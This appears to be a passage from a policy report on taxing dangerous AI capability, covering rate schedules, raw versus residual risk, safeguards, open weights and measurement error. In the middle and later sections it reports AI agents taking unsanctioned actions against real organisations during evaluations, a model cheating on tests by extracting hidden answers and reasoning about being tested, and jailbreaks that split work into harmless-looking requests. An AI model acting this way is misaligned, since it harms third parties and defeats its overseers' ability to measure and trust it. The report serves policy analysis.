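The last step is to apply a rate to the score. The examples in the rest of the report use two invented schedules. Both give the amount a model's developer owes for one year.

- **Tiered:** nothing below a score of 40, $50 million from 40 to 60, and $250 million above 60.
- **Linear:** $10 million for every point above 40, and nothing at or below 40.

| Hazard score | Tiered levy ($ million) | Linear levy ($ million) |
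|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 50 | 200 |
| 61 | 250 | 210 |
| 65 | 250 | 250 |
| 80 | 250 | 400 |

Tiers are simpler and match how developers already classify models. With tiers, the assessor also doesn't have to defend the difference between 72 and 73. But the tiered schedule has notches, points where a tiny change in the base causes a jump in the tax. Going from 60 to 61 adds $200 million to the tiered bill and $10 million to the linear one.

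Suppose that lowering a model's score costs its developer $20 million per point in engineering work and lost customers. Under the linear schedule, the developer won't lower the score, because each point saves only $10 million in tax. Under the tiered schedule, a developer whose model scores 68 will spend $160 million to bring it down to 60 and save $200 million. A developer whose model scores 75 would have to spend $300 million to reach 60, so it pays the tax. If each point does $10 million of harm, the first developer spends $160 million to prevent $80 million of harm. The second has no reason to lower its score by a few points, even when doing so would cost less than the harm it prevents.

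Firms might also restructure to stay under a notch. Faivre and Cen give the same warning about thresholds based on size or compute. Firms near a notch also have the most reason to influence the test, and an honest error costs the most there.

Income tax brackets avoid this problem. Stanford CRFM, a research centre on large AI models, used them in 2023 as an analogy for regulating models in tiers, but a higher tax rate applies only to the income above its threshold, so earning one more dollar never adds thousands to the bill. The linear schedule works the same way, because the rate changes at 40 but the amount owed does not jump. A levy could also keep its tiers and charge a different rate per point in each, for example $2.5 million per point from 40 to 60 and $10 million per point above 60.

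Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers at tier boundaries, with larger buffers in higher tiers, so that measurement error doesn't put a borderline model in too low a tier. Buffers make sense for deciding on precautions, but in a levy, a five-point buffer below 60 would only move the notch to 55, and developers would then aim to score just below 55.

A steeper curve would keep bills low for most models and make them very high for the most dangerous. Sammet and Wale considered a steeper curve for their own tax but preferred a straight line. They imagine a $1 trillion fee on a model large enough to reach human-level general ability, and then an unexpected advance that makes this possible with half the parameters. A linear fee would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, while a strongly curved one might fall by a factor of a million. A levy on tested capability is less exposed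 to this problem, because the model's score would reflect the advance. But a steep curve still requires the legislature to know where on the scale serious danger begins, and an error of a few points would change the bill greatly.

The thresholds would need regular revision, whatever their shape. Governments adjust income tax brackets using a consumer price index, as Stanford CRFM notes, but no such index exists for danger. If better screening of DNA orders made biological attacks harder, a score of 60 would indicate less danger than before, and the tax at that score should fall.

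### When the levy falls due

Caputo and colleagues would classify a system repeatedly, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release. This works for precautions because a company can tighten them as it learns more, but a tax also needs a date on which liability arises.

The best date for the tax to fall due is probably a model's first use for any purpose other than testing, inside or outside the company. The ozone tax similarly covers chemicals that a manufacturer "sold or used". The end of training would be an awkward date because developers go on adjusting a model for months after the main run and abandon some models without using them. Release is much easier to observe, and it is when most outsiders get access. But a tax due only on release would encourage a company to keep its most dangerous model for its own use, where it could still be stolen or escape its operators'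 control. A rule on internal use would be harder to enforce than one on release, since officials would depend on the company's own records.

The Internal Revenue Code also exempts an ozone-depleting chemical if a manufacturer entirely consumes it in making another chemical. The equivalent for AI would be a model that a developer uses only to generate training data for a successor and then deletes. Exempting such a model would be riskier, because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original.

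Developers could pay the tax once or every year. A pound of CFC can escape into the air only once, so a single payment makes sense for the ozone tax. A model can do harm for as long as people can use it, and a yearly tax gives its developer a reason to withdraw old models that earn little. Developers can't withdraw models that anyone can download, so for these, one payment on release would have to cover all future harm. The right amount depends heavily on how fast a model's extra danger fades. At a score of 50, the linear schedule charges $100 million a year. If the harm continued at that level forever, the equivalent single payment would be $2 billion, with future amounts discounted at 5 percent a year. If the harm halved every year as other models caught up, the payment would be no more than $200 million.

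Billing at the end of each year would also help with exposure, since officials could use the actual number of users instead of a forecast. Stanford CRFM argued in 2023 that models should ideally be sorted into tiers by demonstrated impact, and called capability evaluations promising but immature. It also found that nobody had a system for tracking which applications relied on which models, and proposed that providers of high-risk AI systems declare the models they use in a public EU register. Officials could then make a rough count of ordinary users, even for downloadable models. The count would miss attackers, the users who matter most here, because they would not register.

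Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing a model when added software or other upgrades make it more capable. To limit the work, they suggest grouping similar older models and testing one from each group. They acknowledge that it isn't yet clear whether models trained on similar amounts of data and compute would respond alike.

For upgrades, the simplest rule is to charge only for the increase in score. Suppose a model scores 55 and another company fine-tunes it. If the result is a medical chatbot that still scores 55, the company owes nothing. If it is a hacking tool that scores 63, the company owes $80 million under the linear schedule, or $200 million under the tiered one. Splitting the work into stages wouldn't reduce the tax, since the increases add up to the same total. Sammet and Wale make their tax linear partly so that a developer can't save money by training on the data in several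 portions. They would also treat a model with one altered parameter as the same model, and call it new only if training began from fresh weights.

Faivre and Cen point out that most companies adapt models made by others, and that a tax on every form of training could discourage useful adaptation. Taxing only the increase in dangerous capability also answers part of this concern. A company that adds none would owe nothing, though someone would still have to confirm that. The ozone tax suggests how paperwork can grow when a tax reaches further down the supply chain. According to Boroshok, 980 businesses paid the floor stocks tax in 1995 and 190 paid tax on chemicals they sold or used, but the 980 together paid only a seventh as much as the 190. A capability levy could limit the paperwork by requiring a new assessment only when an adapted model fails a short screening test.

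### The first model at a new level

Both schedules tax models with the same score equally. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal argues that this is a mistake. A thousand motorists do roughly a thousand times the harm of one, the commenter says, but the first company to reach a new level of AI capability adds far more risk than the companies that follow. The commenter suggests basing the tax on how a model compares with the most advanced one at the time, but acknowledges that this rests on an intuition about where the risk comes from.

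Suppose three companies release models with a score of 70. The first adds $300 million a year of expected harm, the second adds $60 million because most attackers already have what they need, and the third adds $20 million. The linear schedule charges each company $300 million, or $900 million in total for $380 million of harm. Lowering the rate until the total equals the harm would bring each bill to about $127 million. The first company would then pay less than half of the harm it adds, while the second would pay about twice the harm it adds and the third about six times.

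A levy could instead charge only for points above the score of the best model already available. If that model scores 60, the first company to reach 70 owes $100 million under the linear schedule, and a company that reaches 70 later owes nothing. This would give every company a reason to let a rival go first, which would slow the advance of dangerous capability. It would also favour companies that copy the leader's work over the leader.

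The order of release can be misleading, though. If a rival was going to release an equivalent model three months later, the leader has only brought the harm forward by three months, which in this example amounts to $75 million rather than $300 million. If two equal models are already on the market, removing either one would change very little, so a tax on each model's marginal harm, measured at that point, would collect almost nothing from either company, even though the two models together add a great deal of harm.

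A follower's model can also be more dangerous than the leader's. If the leader gives access only to a few vetted customers and a follower publishes its weights, the follower's model is the first that most attackers can get. The assessor would have to compare a model with the best one already available to the people likely to misuse it, and would need to know how well each company restricts access.

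## Taxing capability before or after safeguards

Developers use several safeguards to keep a model's dangerous abilities away from attackers. They restrict access, train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that detect and block such requests) and protect the weights from theft. A levy could charge for raw capability (what the model can do with its safeguards off) or for residual risk (the risk that remains with them on). For a well-protected model, the bill for residual risk could be about a tenth of the bill for raw capability.

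### What each levy would charge

The expected harm from misuse in one year is

expected harm = C × A × [(1 − T) × S + T].

C is the average harm that one attempt would do if nothing stopped it, so it rises with the model's capability. A is the number of attempts in the year, and S is the share that get past the safeguards. T is the chance that somebody steals the weights at the start of the year. If that happens, no safeguard stops any attempt.

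Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year that would each do $4 million of harm on average. Without safeguards, the expected harm is $400 million, the same as the linear schedule's tax on a hazard score of 80. Safeguards that stop 90 percent of attempts reduce the expected harm to $40 million. A 2 percent chance of theft raises it to (0.98 × $40 million) + (0.02 × $400 million), or $47.2 million.

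| Protection | Expected harm ($ million) | Raw levy ($ million) | Residual levy ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Stops 90% of attempts, 2% chance of theft | 47.2 | 400 | 47.2 |
| Stops 95% of attempts, 2% chance of theft | 27.6 | 400 | 27.6 |
| Stops 90% of attempts, 1% chance of theft | 43.6 | 400 | 43.6 |
| Published weights, same number of attempts | 400 | 400 | 400 |

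The residual levy matches the harm in every row, but only because the example assumes values for S and T, which nobody knows for real models.

The choice of tax base changes what developers do to lower their bills. Faivre and Cen give an example from data centres, where a tax on electricity use encourages efficiency and a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier demand. Suppose the safeguards that stop 90 percent of attempts cost $30 million a year. Under a residual levy, adding them cuts the developer's tax by $352.8 million. Under a raw levy, they don't reduce the tax, and the developer can lower its bill only by removing dangerous abilities from the model itself or not building them in.

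A raw levy can also stop models that do more good than harm. Suppose the protected model makes an annual profit of $200 million before the levy. Its developer would withdraw it rather than pay $400 million, although the expected harm is only $47.2 million. The state could lower the rate until the levy was $47.2 million, but a developer with an equally capable model and no safeguards would then pay the same amount for $400 million of expected harm.

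Under the formula, theft also accounts for a larger share of the expected harm as the other safeguards improve. If they stopped 99 percent of attempts, the expected harm would be $11.9 million, about two thirds of it from the chance of theft. Even perfect classifiers would leave $8 million of expected harm if that chance remained at 2 percent.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public, and its classifiers block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly.

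When Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The classifiers consistently flagged requests in Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced full working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. Firefox has since fixed those flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

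An assessor who tested only Fable's cyber skills would therefore mostly be scoring Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 scored 50 and Mythos 5.1 scored 80, the tax under the linear schedule would be $100 million for Fable and $400 million for Mythos, even though anyone who stole the weights behind Fable would also have Mythos.

Charging for each product separately would also tax the same weights twice. A raw levy can avoid this by charging once per set of weights, while a residual levy can add up the harm from each way of accessing the model. Suppose one of the 100 attempts comes from a vetted customer and meets no safeguards, while the other 99 face the public version's safeguards. Expected harm then rises from $47.2 million to $50.7 million, so careful vetting keeps the cost of the restricted product low.

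OpenAI also offers different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helps with defensive work such as secure code review but blocks the creation of exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a small group of testers will get the advanced cyber abilities first, followed by members of a programme called Daybreak Blue. The post's test results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default version, so a levy would have to specify which version to measure.

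Even switching off every classifier doesn't reveal a model's full capability, because developers also train the model itself to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra scored 63.33 percent, below the expert baseline of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal or incomplete safe answer as a success, the score rose to 90 percent. If a raw levy set its threshold at the expert baseline, whether OpenAI owed anything would depend on how refusals were scored.

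OpenAI uses the higher figure as a conservative upper bound. That is sensible for choosing precautions, but under a tax, a model that refused every question and knew none of the answers would score 100 percent. Anthropic ran some of its tests on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, but this was an earlier snapshot of the model and still occasionally refused. Taxing capability before safeguards would probably mean requiring developers to supply a helpful-only version of the finished model.

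### Harm when the safeguards are off

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found that a model can do harm even during a test. In a cyber evaluation that began in July 2026, it ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than Astra, took the other two. OpenAI says the institute had disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers to measure the model's underlying capability.

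SecurityBrief UK reports that the versions involved were not commercially available, so a residual levy covering only products on sale would have missed this harm. It would also have missed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. To measure residual risk properly, an assessor would have to include testing and internal use, where those safeguards may be off.

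These incidents also don't fit the formula neatly, since no attacker made an attempt. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate route to harm, alongside misuse. A could include the model's own attempts, but the evidence on how often Astra would make them is contradictory. UK AISI found that, in simulations, Astra conducts unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

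OpenAI's own tests, run without cyber safeguards, suggest the opposite. Researchers planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The two sets of tests used different situations, so both results may be right. Both sets measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, so a raw levy would leave them out. A residual levy would need to include them, and the choice of test could decide which model owed more.

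### How safety frameworks count safeguards

Company frameworks mostly keep capability and safeguards separate. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level because of what the model can do with the right tools and access. It then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for the model to be released. Astra stayed at Critical, so a levy on capability before safeguards could use that designation as its base.

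Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also defines its two cyber tiers by capability. Tier 1 models can give meaningful help with known attack techniques, while Tier 2 models can carry out whole operations on their own and develop new methods. Anthropic uses the tier to help decide which safeguards to develop before broad release. It puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but says the model is getting closer to Tier 2.

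Such frameworks wouldn't always give a tax office the information it needs, though. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already in place. This makes sense for a company that will apply the safeguards either way, but a tax office that taxes capability before safeguards would still need to know whether the model had crossed the threshold.

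Caputo and colleagues come closer to a residual base, since they define tiers by expected harm and let safeguards move a system into a lower tier. They cite a draft of the EU code as an example of official support for risk tiers. But they warn that, as long as attackers can remove or bypass safeguards, an extremely capable system may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever safeguards its developer adds. A levy could reflect this by giving systems above a certain hazard score no reduction for safeguards.

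### Open weights

Developers who publish their weights give up most of their safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without classifiers and train it to stop refusing. In the formula, S rises to 1, and theft makes no difference because anyone can already get the weights. If the number of attempts stays the same, publishing the protected model raises its expected harm from $47.2 million to $400 million.

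A residual levy would rise by the same $352.8 million, while a raw levy wouldn't change. The raw levy leaves out most of the harm that publication adds in this example, though it may seem fair because it treats open and closed models alike. If publication also increased the number of attackers, the harm would rise further but the hazard score wouldn't change, as happened with model E in the earlier example.

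The strongest objection to charging developers of open models for the full residual risk is that they often can't collect the benefits. Suppose a published model is worth $600 million a year to researchers and small businesses that download it free. That exceeds the model's $400 million of expected harm, but a developer with no revenue from it could not pay the levy and would keep the weights closed. The state could subsidise the release, but it would then need to estimate the benefits as well as the harm. Caputo and colleagues think measuring benefits may be even harder than measuring risks.

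The levy might also encourage developers to look for safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published. Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights would lower C and reduce the tax on either base, provided users couldn't easily train it back in.

### Which base is easier to defend

Taxing capability before safeguards requires fewer estimates than taxing it after, but the assessor still has to determine what the model can do, and testers can disagree about that. OpenAI reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also found that offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the abilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A tax on capability after safeguards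 would face the same disagreement, as well as new ones about how well the safeguards work.

Those safeguards are harder to measure than published figures can suggest. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the example, these rates would leave $34 million of expected harm with Astra's refusals and $164 million with Sol's, before counting theft. But the test prompts aren't a random sample of what attackers will try. For similar tests in the system card, OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse.

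Attackers can also try again. If a safeguard stops 90 percent of tries and each try is independent, someone who makes ten tries has a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once. If each of the 100 attackers in the example made ten tries, expected harm would be about $263 million instead of $47.2 million. OpenAI partly addresses this by also reporting how often a model withstands all of a given number of attacks.

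Outside tests of Fable 5.1 are more encouraging. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working end-to-end exploit from Fable alone. In four of the ten sessions where its testers split the job into harmless-looking requests, they eventually produced an exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop many attacks, but 74 hours of testing can't show how well they will work over a year against people who share successful methods.

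Rewarding safeguards that don't work could be dangerous. Suppose the assessor accepts the 90 percent figure and charges $47.2 million, but persistence raises the true expected harm to $263 million. A developer earning $200 million from the model would pay the levy and release it, even though the expected harm exceeds the earnings. A raw levy would stop that release, but it would also stop it if the safeguards worked. If the possible harm is irreversible, wrongly trusting the safeguards is probably the worse mistake.

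The argument that a residual levy encourages safeguards is still strong. Companies already add expensive safeguards without a tax, but competition gives them a reason to spend less on them. OpenAI says stronger security in its research environments has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic accepts that Fable's classifiers will block some legitimate work. A raw levy would add to a developer's costs without making any of these precautions more worthwhile.

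A regulator could keep a raw levy and require safeguards by law. Caputo and colleagues suggest that this approach may be better while the science is immature or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk. The alternative is to let companies choose the cheapest ways to reach an acceptable level of risk. Caputo and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical refusal technique that costs $500,000 and reduces successful elicitation by 10 percent. In the example here, stopping a tenth of the attempts that still get past the safeguards would prevent about $3.9 million of expected harm. A residual levy would give the developer a reason to adopt the technique even before regulators knew about it.

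### Credits for verified safeguards

A compromise is to start with the tax on the model's capability before safeguards and subtract credits for safeguards that an assessor has verified. The developer would have to prove that its safeguards work, and would pay more if there were any doubt.

Suppose the developer says that its safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts, but the tests support only 70 percent with confidence. With the same 2 percent chance of theft, the bill would be $125.6 million. Better evidence for the 90 percent figure would save the developer $78.4 million, giving it a good reason to pay for more testing. A company with untested safeguards would pay the full $400 million.

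Credits for safeguards should reduce the final bill rather than the model's tier. If safeguards could move a model from the top tier to the one below, a slight change in the evidence could alter the bill by $200 million. A proportional credit would avoid that jump. The law could also cap credits at, say, 85 percent of the bill before credits, which would leave at least $60 million to pay in this example. The cap would account for undiscovered jailbreaks, but it would remove the tax incentive to improve safeguards beyond that point.

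The state could also suspend the credit when the safeguards fail. If a serious jailbreak worked for 30 days, charging the raw rate for that period would add about $29 million to a bill of $47.2 million. Fixing the jailbreak a day sooner would save the developer nearly $1 million. The law would need to define a serious jailbreak, and it could draw on the four measures Anthropic already uses to grade them: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. However, a developer might look less hard for jailbreaks if finding one raised its tax.

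Developers should get no credit for safeguards that users can remove from published weights. They should also get no credit for testing or internal use with the safeguards switched off, unless they can show that isolation and monitoring contain the model. With those limits, a tax on capability before safeguards, with credits for safeguards, seems better for addressing misuse by customers than a simple tax on capability either before or after safeguards, because it rewards protection without relying on the developer's claims.

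Credits for protecting the weights would be harder to justify. In the example, reducing the chance of theft from 2 percent to 1 percent lowers the expected harm by $3.6 million, but no test could reliably tell those two chances apart. Theft of frontier weights should also be rare, so a year without one is weak evidence of good security. Caputo and colleagues suggest that protection against theft may be worth requiring regardless of cost. A minimum security standard, with no tax credit for meeting it, would avoid basing the tax on a probability that nobody can measure.

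## Measurement error and the size of the bill

A hazard score is an estimate, and an assessor who tested the same model again would probably get a slightly different number. This random error comes from using few tasks and from variation between runs, and it averages out over many tests. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time, for instance because the tasks are faulty, and more testing of the same sort won't remove it. Random error matters most when the levy has sharp tiers, but systematic error is a problem under any schedule. Recent audits of well-known AI tests have found a lot of systematic error.

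### Random error in a test score

Suppose for simplicity that the hazard score is just the percentage of tasks a model passes. If it passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one) is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

For 150 tasks and a true pass rate of 57 percent, the standard error of the measured score is √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 150), or about 4 percentage points. The measured score will be within 4 points of the true rate about two thirds of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, because the number of tasks is under the square root.

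The error is larger if the tasks resemble one another. Suppose the 150 tasks form 30 families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The 150 tasks then provide about as much information as 50 independent tasks, and the standard error rises to 7 points.

Measuring how much a model helps people adds more error. The hazard formula divides the novices' improvement by the gap between novices and experts, which magnifies any error in the measured improvement. If each of the three success rates in the earlier example (10, 34 and 70 percent) came from 150 independent results, the score of 40 would have a standard error of about 7 points. With about 75 novices in each group, as in the laboratory trial of 153 people, the standard error would be nearly 10 points even if the assessor knew the experts' rate exactly.

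Running the same tasks again removes only part of the error. Suppose a model always passes 70 of the 150 tasks, always fails 50, and passes the other 30 half the time. Its score will vary by only about 1.8 points from run to run. Most of the 4-point error comes from which 150 tasks the assessor happened to write, and only new tasks can reduce that part.

Published results can be much less certain than this. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes.

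### What a four-point error does to the bill

A developer whose model has a true score of 57 owes $50 million under the tiered schedule. With a 4-point standard error, the measured score has about a 23 percent chance of exceeding 60, which would raise the bill to $250 million. The expected bill is therefore about $95 million (0.773 × $50 million + 0.227 × $250 million). Under the linear schedule, overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so the expected bill is the correct $170 million, although a typical bill will be wrong by about $40 million.

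Errors in the tiered levy also favour the more dangerous model. A developer whose model has a true score of 63 owes $250 million but pays $205 million on average. The treasury might not notice, since overpayment by the developer of the less dangerous model offsets this shortfall.

Random error can raise the average bill even under the linear schedule, because the schedule has a bend at 40. A model with a true score of exactly 40 should owe nothing, but half the time it will score higher, so its expected bill is about $16 million. A levy that doubled with every ten points, as expected harm did in an earlier example, would overcharge by 4 percent on average with a 4-point error and by 27 percent with a 10-point error. An assessor who knew the size of the random error could reduce the rate to compensate.

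### When error changes what developers do

An inaccurate bill doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. In *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, Kaplow and Shavell (1996) argue that accurate damages in lawsuits lead people to take suitable precautions if they know how much harm they might do. But to the degree that they don't know this when they choose their precautions, accuracy can't influence them and so has no social value.

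Kaplow (1994) makes a similar argument about taxes in *Accuracy, Complexity, and the Income Tax*. If taxpayers can't predict the error and don't mind risk, errors affect their choices only if the average error changes with their income. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to remove biology papers from its training data. Under the linear levy, lowering the true score by one point saves the developer $10 million on average, however noisy the test is. If each point also does $10 million of harm, the developer will choose as it would with a perfect test.

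This doesn't hold for a schedule with notches. In a later article, *Information and the Aim of Adjudication* (2015), Kaplow notes that under negligence law, where someone who was careful enough pays nothing, a small change in behaviour can greatly change expected payments. People may then be too cautious. Suppose a model has a true score of 65 and each point costs $15 million to remove. With a perfect test and the tiered levy, the developer would stop at 60. With a 4-point error, it would continue to 57, because a model that really scores 60 still has an even chance of landing in the upper tier. Removing those three extra points costs $45 million but prevents only $30 million of harm.

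Risk aversion can also change the result. Kaplow measures the cost of random error by the amount a taxpayer would pay for insurance against it. He thinks this amount is small for companies, since shareholders can spread the risk of tax errors over many investments. That seems reasonable for a large developer facing a $40 million error, but a start-up with one model might not survive an unexpected $200 million bill. It might avoid any work that could raise its score, including useful work.

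Errors do more harm when taxpayers can predict them. In Kaplow's example, half of taxpayers know their effective rate will be e above the official rate t, and the other half know theirs will be e below it. The economic damage is proportional to the average of (t + e)² and (t − e)², which is t² + e². The t² term is the ordinary damage from an income tax. A corrective tax at the right rate does no such damage, so only e² remains, and doubling a predictable error quadruples the damage.

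The error that matters here is in how much tax a developer saves by removing a point. If the test overstates every model's score by five points, the linear bill rises by $50 million, but removing a point still saves $10 million. If the test registers only half of any real reduction, removing a point saves $5 million, so a developer won't spend $8 million to remove one, even though doing so would prevent $10 million of harm.

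Developers could learn to predict much of what looks like random error. If the assessor uses the same 150 tasks every year, a developer that has a copy can run them as often as it likes and find out whether they make its model's score too high or too low. Using new, secret tasks each year would keep this part of the error unpredictable.

Even an unpredictable error can affect whether a model is released, because a developer that receives the bill before release can still withhold the model. Suppose a model has a true score of 57 and would do $170 million of harm and earn $180 million. It should be released, but under the linear levy there is a 40 percent chance that its measured score will be above 58 and the developer will withhold it. The loss would be only $10 million, the difference between the model's earnings and its harm. Under the tiered levy, the developer would withhold any model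 that had a measured score above 60 and would earn less than $250 million, so the loss could be much larger.

### Systematic error in recent tests

The tests with the best-documented errors mostly measure general ability rather than danger. But experts built them and many outsiders have examined them, so there is little reason to expect fewer errors in the tests used to set a levy, especially if the assessor has to keep those tests secret.

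The widest range of estimates for a single result comes from METR (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

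Suppose a levy assigned 50 points to a horizon of 11.3 hours and ten more for each doubling. The linear bill would be $100 million if cheating counted as failure, about $365 million if the assessor discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and at least $558 million if cheating counted as success. Random error would also matter. METR's range for the lowest estimate is 5 to 40 hours, which corresponds to bills from zero to about $282 million. It isn't obvious which scoring rule a levy should use, because a model that breaks into the test's files shows some hacking skill without showing that it can do the task.

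Test settings can matter almost as much as scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent on the second harness, 34 points above its best score on the standard one.

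If these were hazard scores, the linear bill would be $227 million with one harness and $599 million with the other. The tiered bill would be $250 million with both, because errors that don't cross a tier boundary don't change it. But Astra scored only 54.8 percent on the standard harness at a lower effort setting, so using that setting would be enough to move the model down a tier and save OpenAI $200 million.

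A neutral harness lets testers compare developers on equal terms, which is why ARC Prize keeps it, but it can miss much of what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers will use whatever works best, so a levy should probably use the best harness available for each model, even though this makes the scores harder to compare.

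Faulty tasks are another common source of error. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, had serious flaws. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions because they required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the whole set. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

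The same audit also found leaks that made models look stronger. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. The flaws made models look weaker, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel for any particular model.

OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the test's 731 tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. One reason is that some checks accept incomplete fixes, and another is that some models copy solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test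 is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog and so weaker evidence, reports that the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent when testers blocked access to those records and restricted the internet. Under the linear schedule, a difference of that size changes the tax bill by $141 million.

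Errors that affect all models alike are easier to deal with. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and checked by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and by June the figure was 42 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed similar. A levy based on the old version would have undercharged every developer while putting them in roughly the right order. The regulator could correct for such a bias in the rate, as with the old fuel-economy ratings that Jacobsen and colleagues studied, but only if it knew about the bias. FrontierMath had been in use for some time before anyone measured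 its errors.

A task without flaws can still measure the wrong thing. For example, models that passed expert-level biology exams gave novices poor advice in the laboratory. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment, and warns that if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, they may have learned to avoid detection. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make such a result look more precise without making it more accurate. The same would be true if a developer deliberately understated its model's capabilities.

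### Tests that become too easy

When a model passes every task, its score shows only that its ability is at or beyond the top of the scale. Because p is 1, the formula for the standard error gives zero, which makes the result look perfectly precise. The linear schedule caps the bill at $600 million, so a developer whose model scores 100 can make it more dangerous without paying more tax.

Some cyber tests have already reached this point, but others haven't. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. On ExploitBench, Sol scored 78.5 percent and Astra 100 percent. On ExploitGym, Sol scored 30.3 percent and Astra 42.4 percent. The table treats each result as a hazard score.

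| Test | Linear bill for Sol ($ million) | Linear bill for Astra ($ million) | Tiered bill for Sol ($ million) | Tiered bill for Astra ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 385 | 600 | 250 | 250 |
| ExploitGym | 0 | 24 | 0 | 50 |

Both tests rank Astra above Sol, but the choice of test changes Astra's linear bill by $576 million. A pass rate has no natural connection to harm because it depends on how hard the test's designers made the tasks. An assessor would have to decide how much danger a 42 percent pass rate on ExploitGym represents before using it in a levy.

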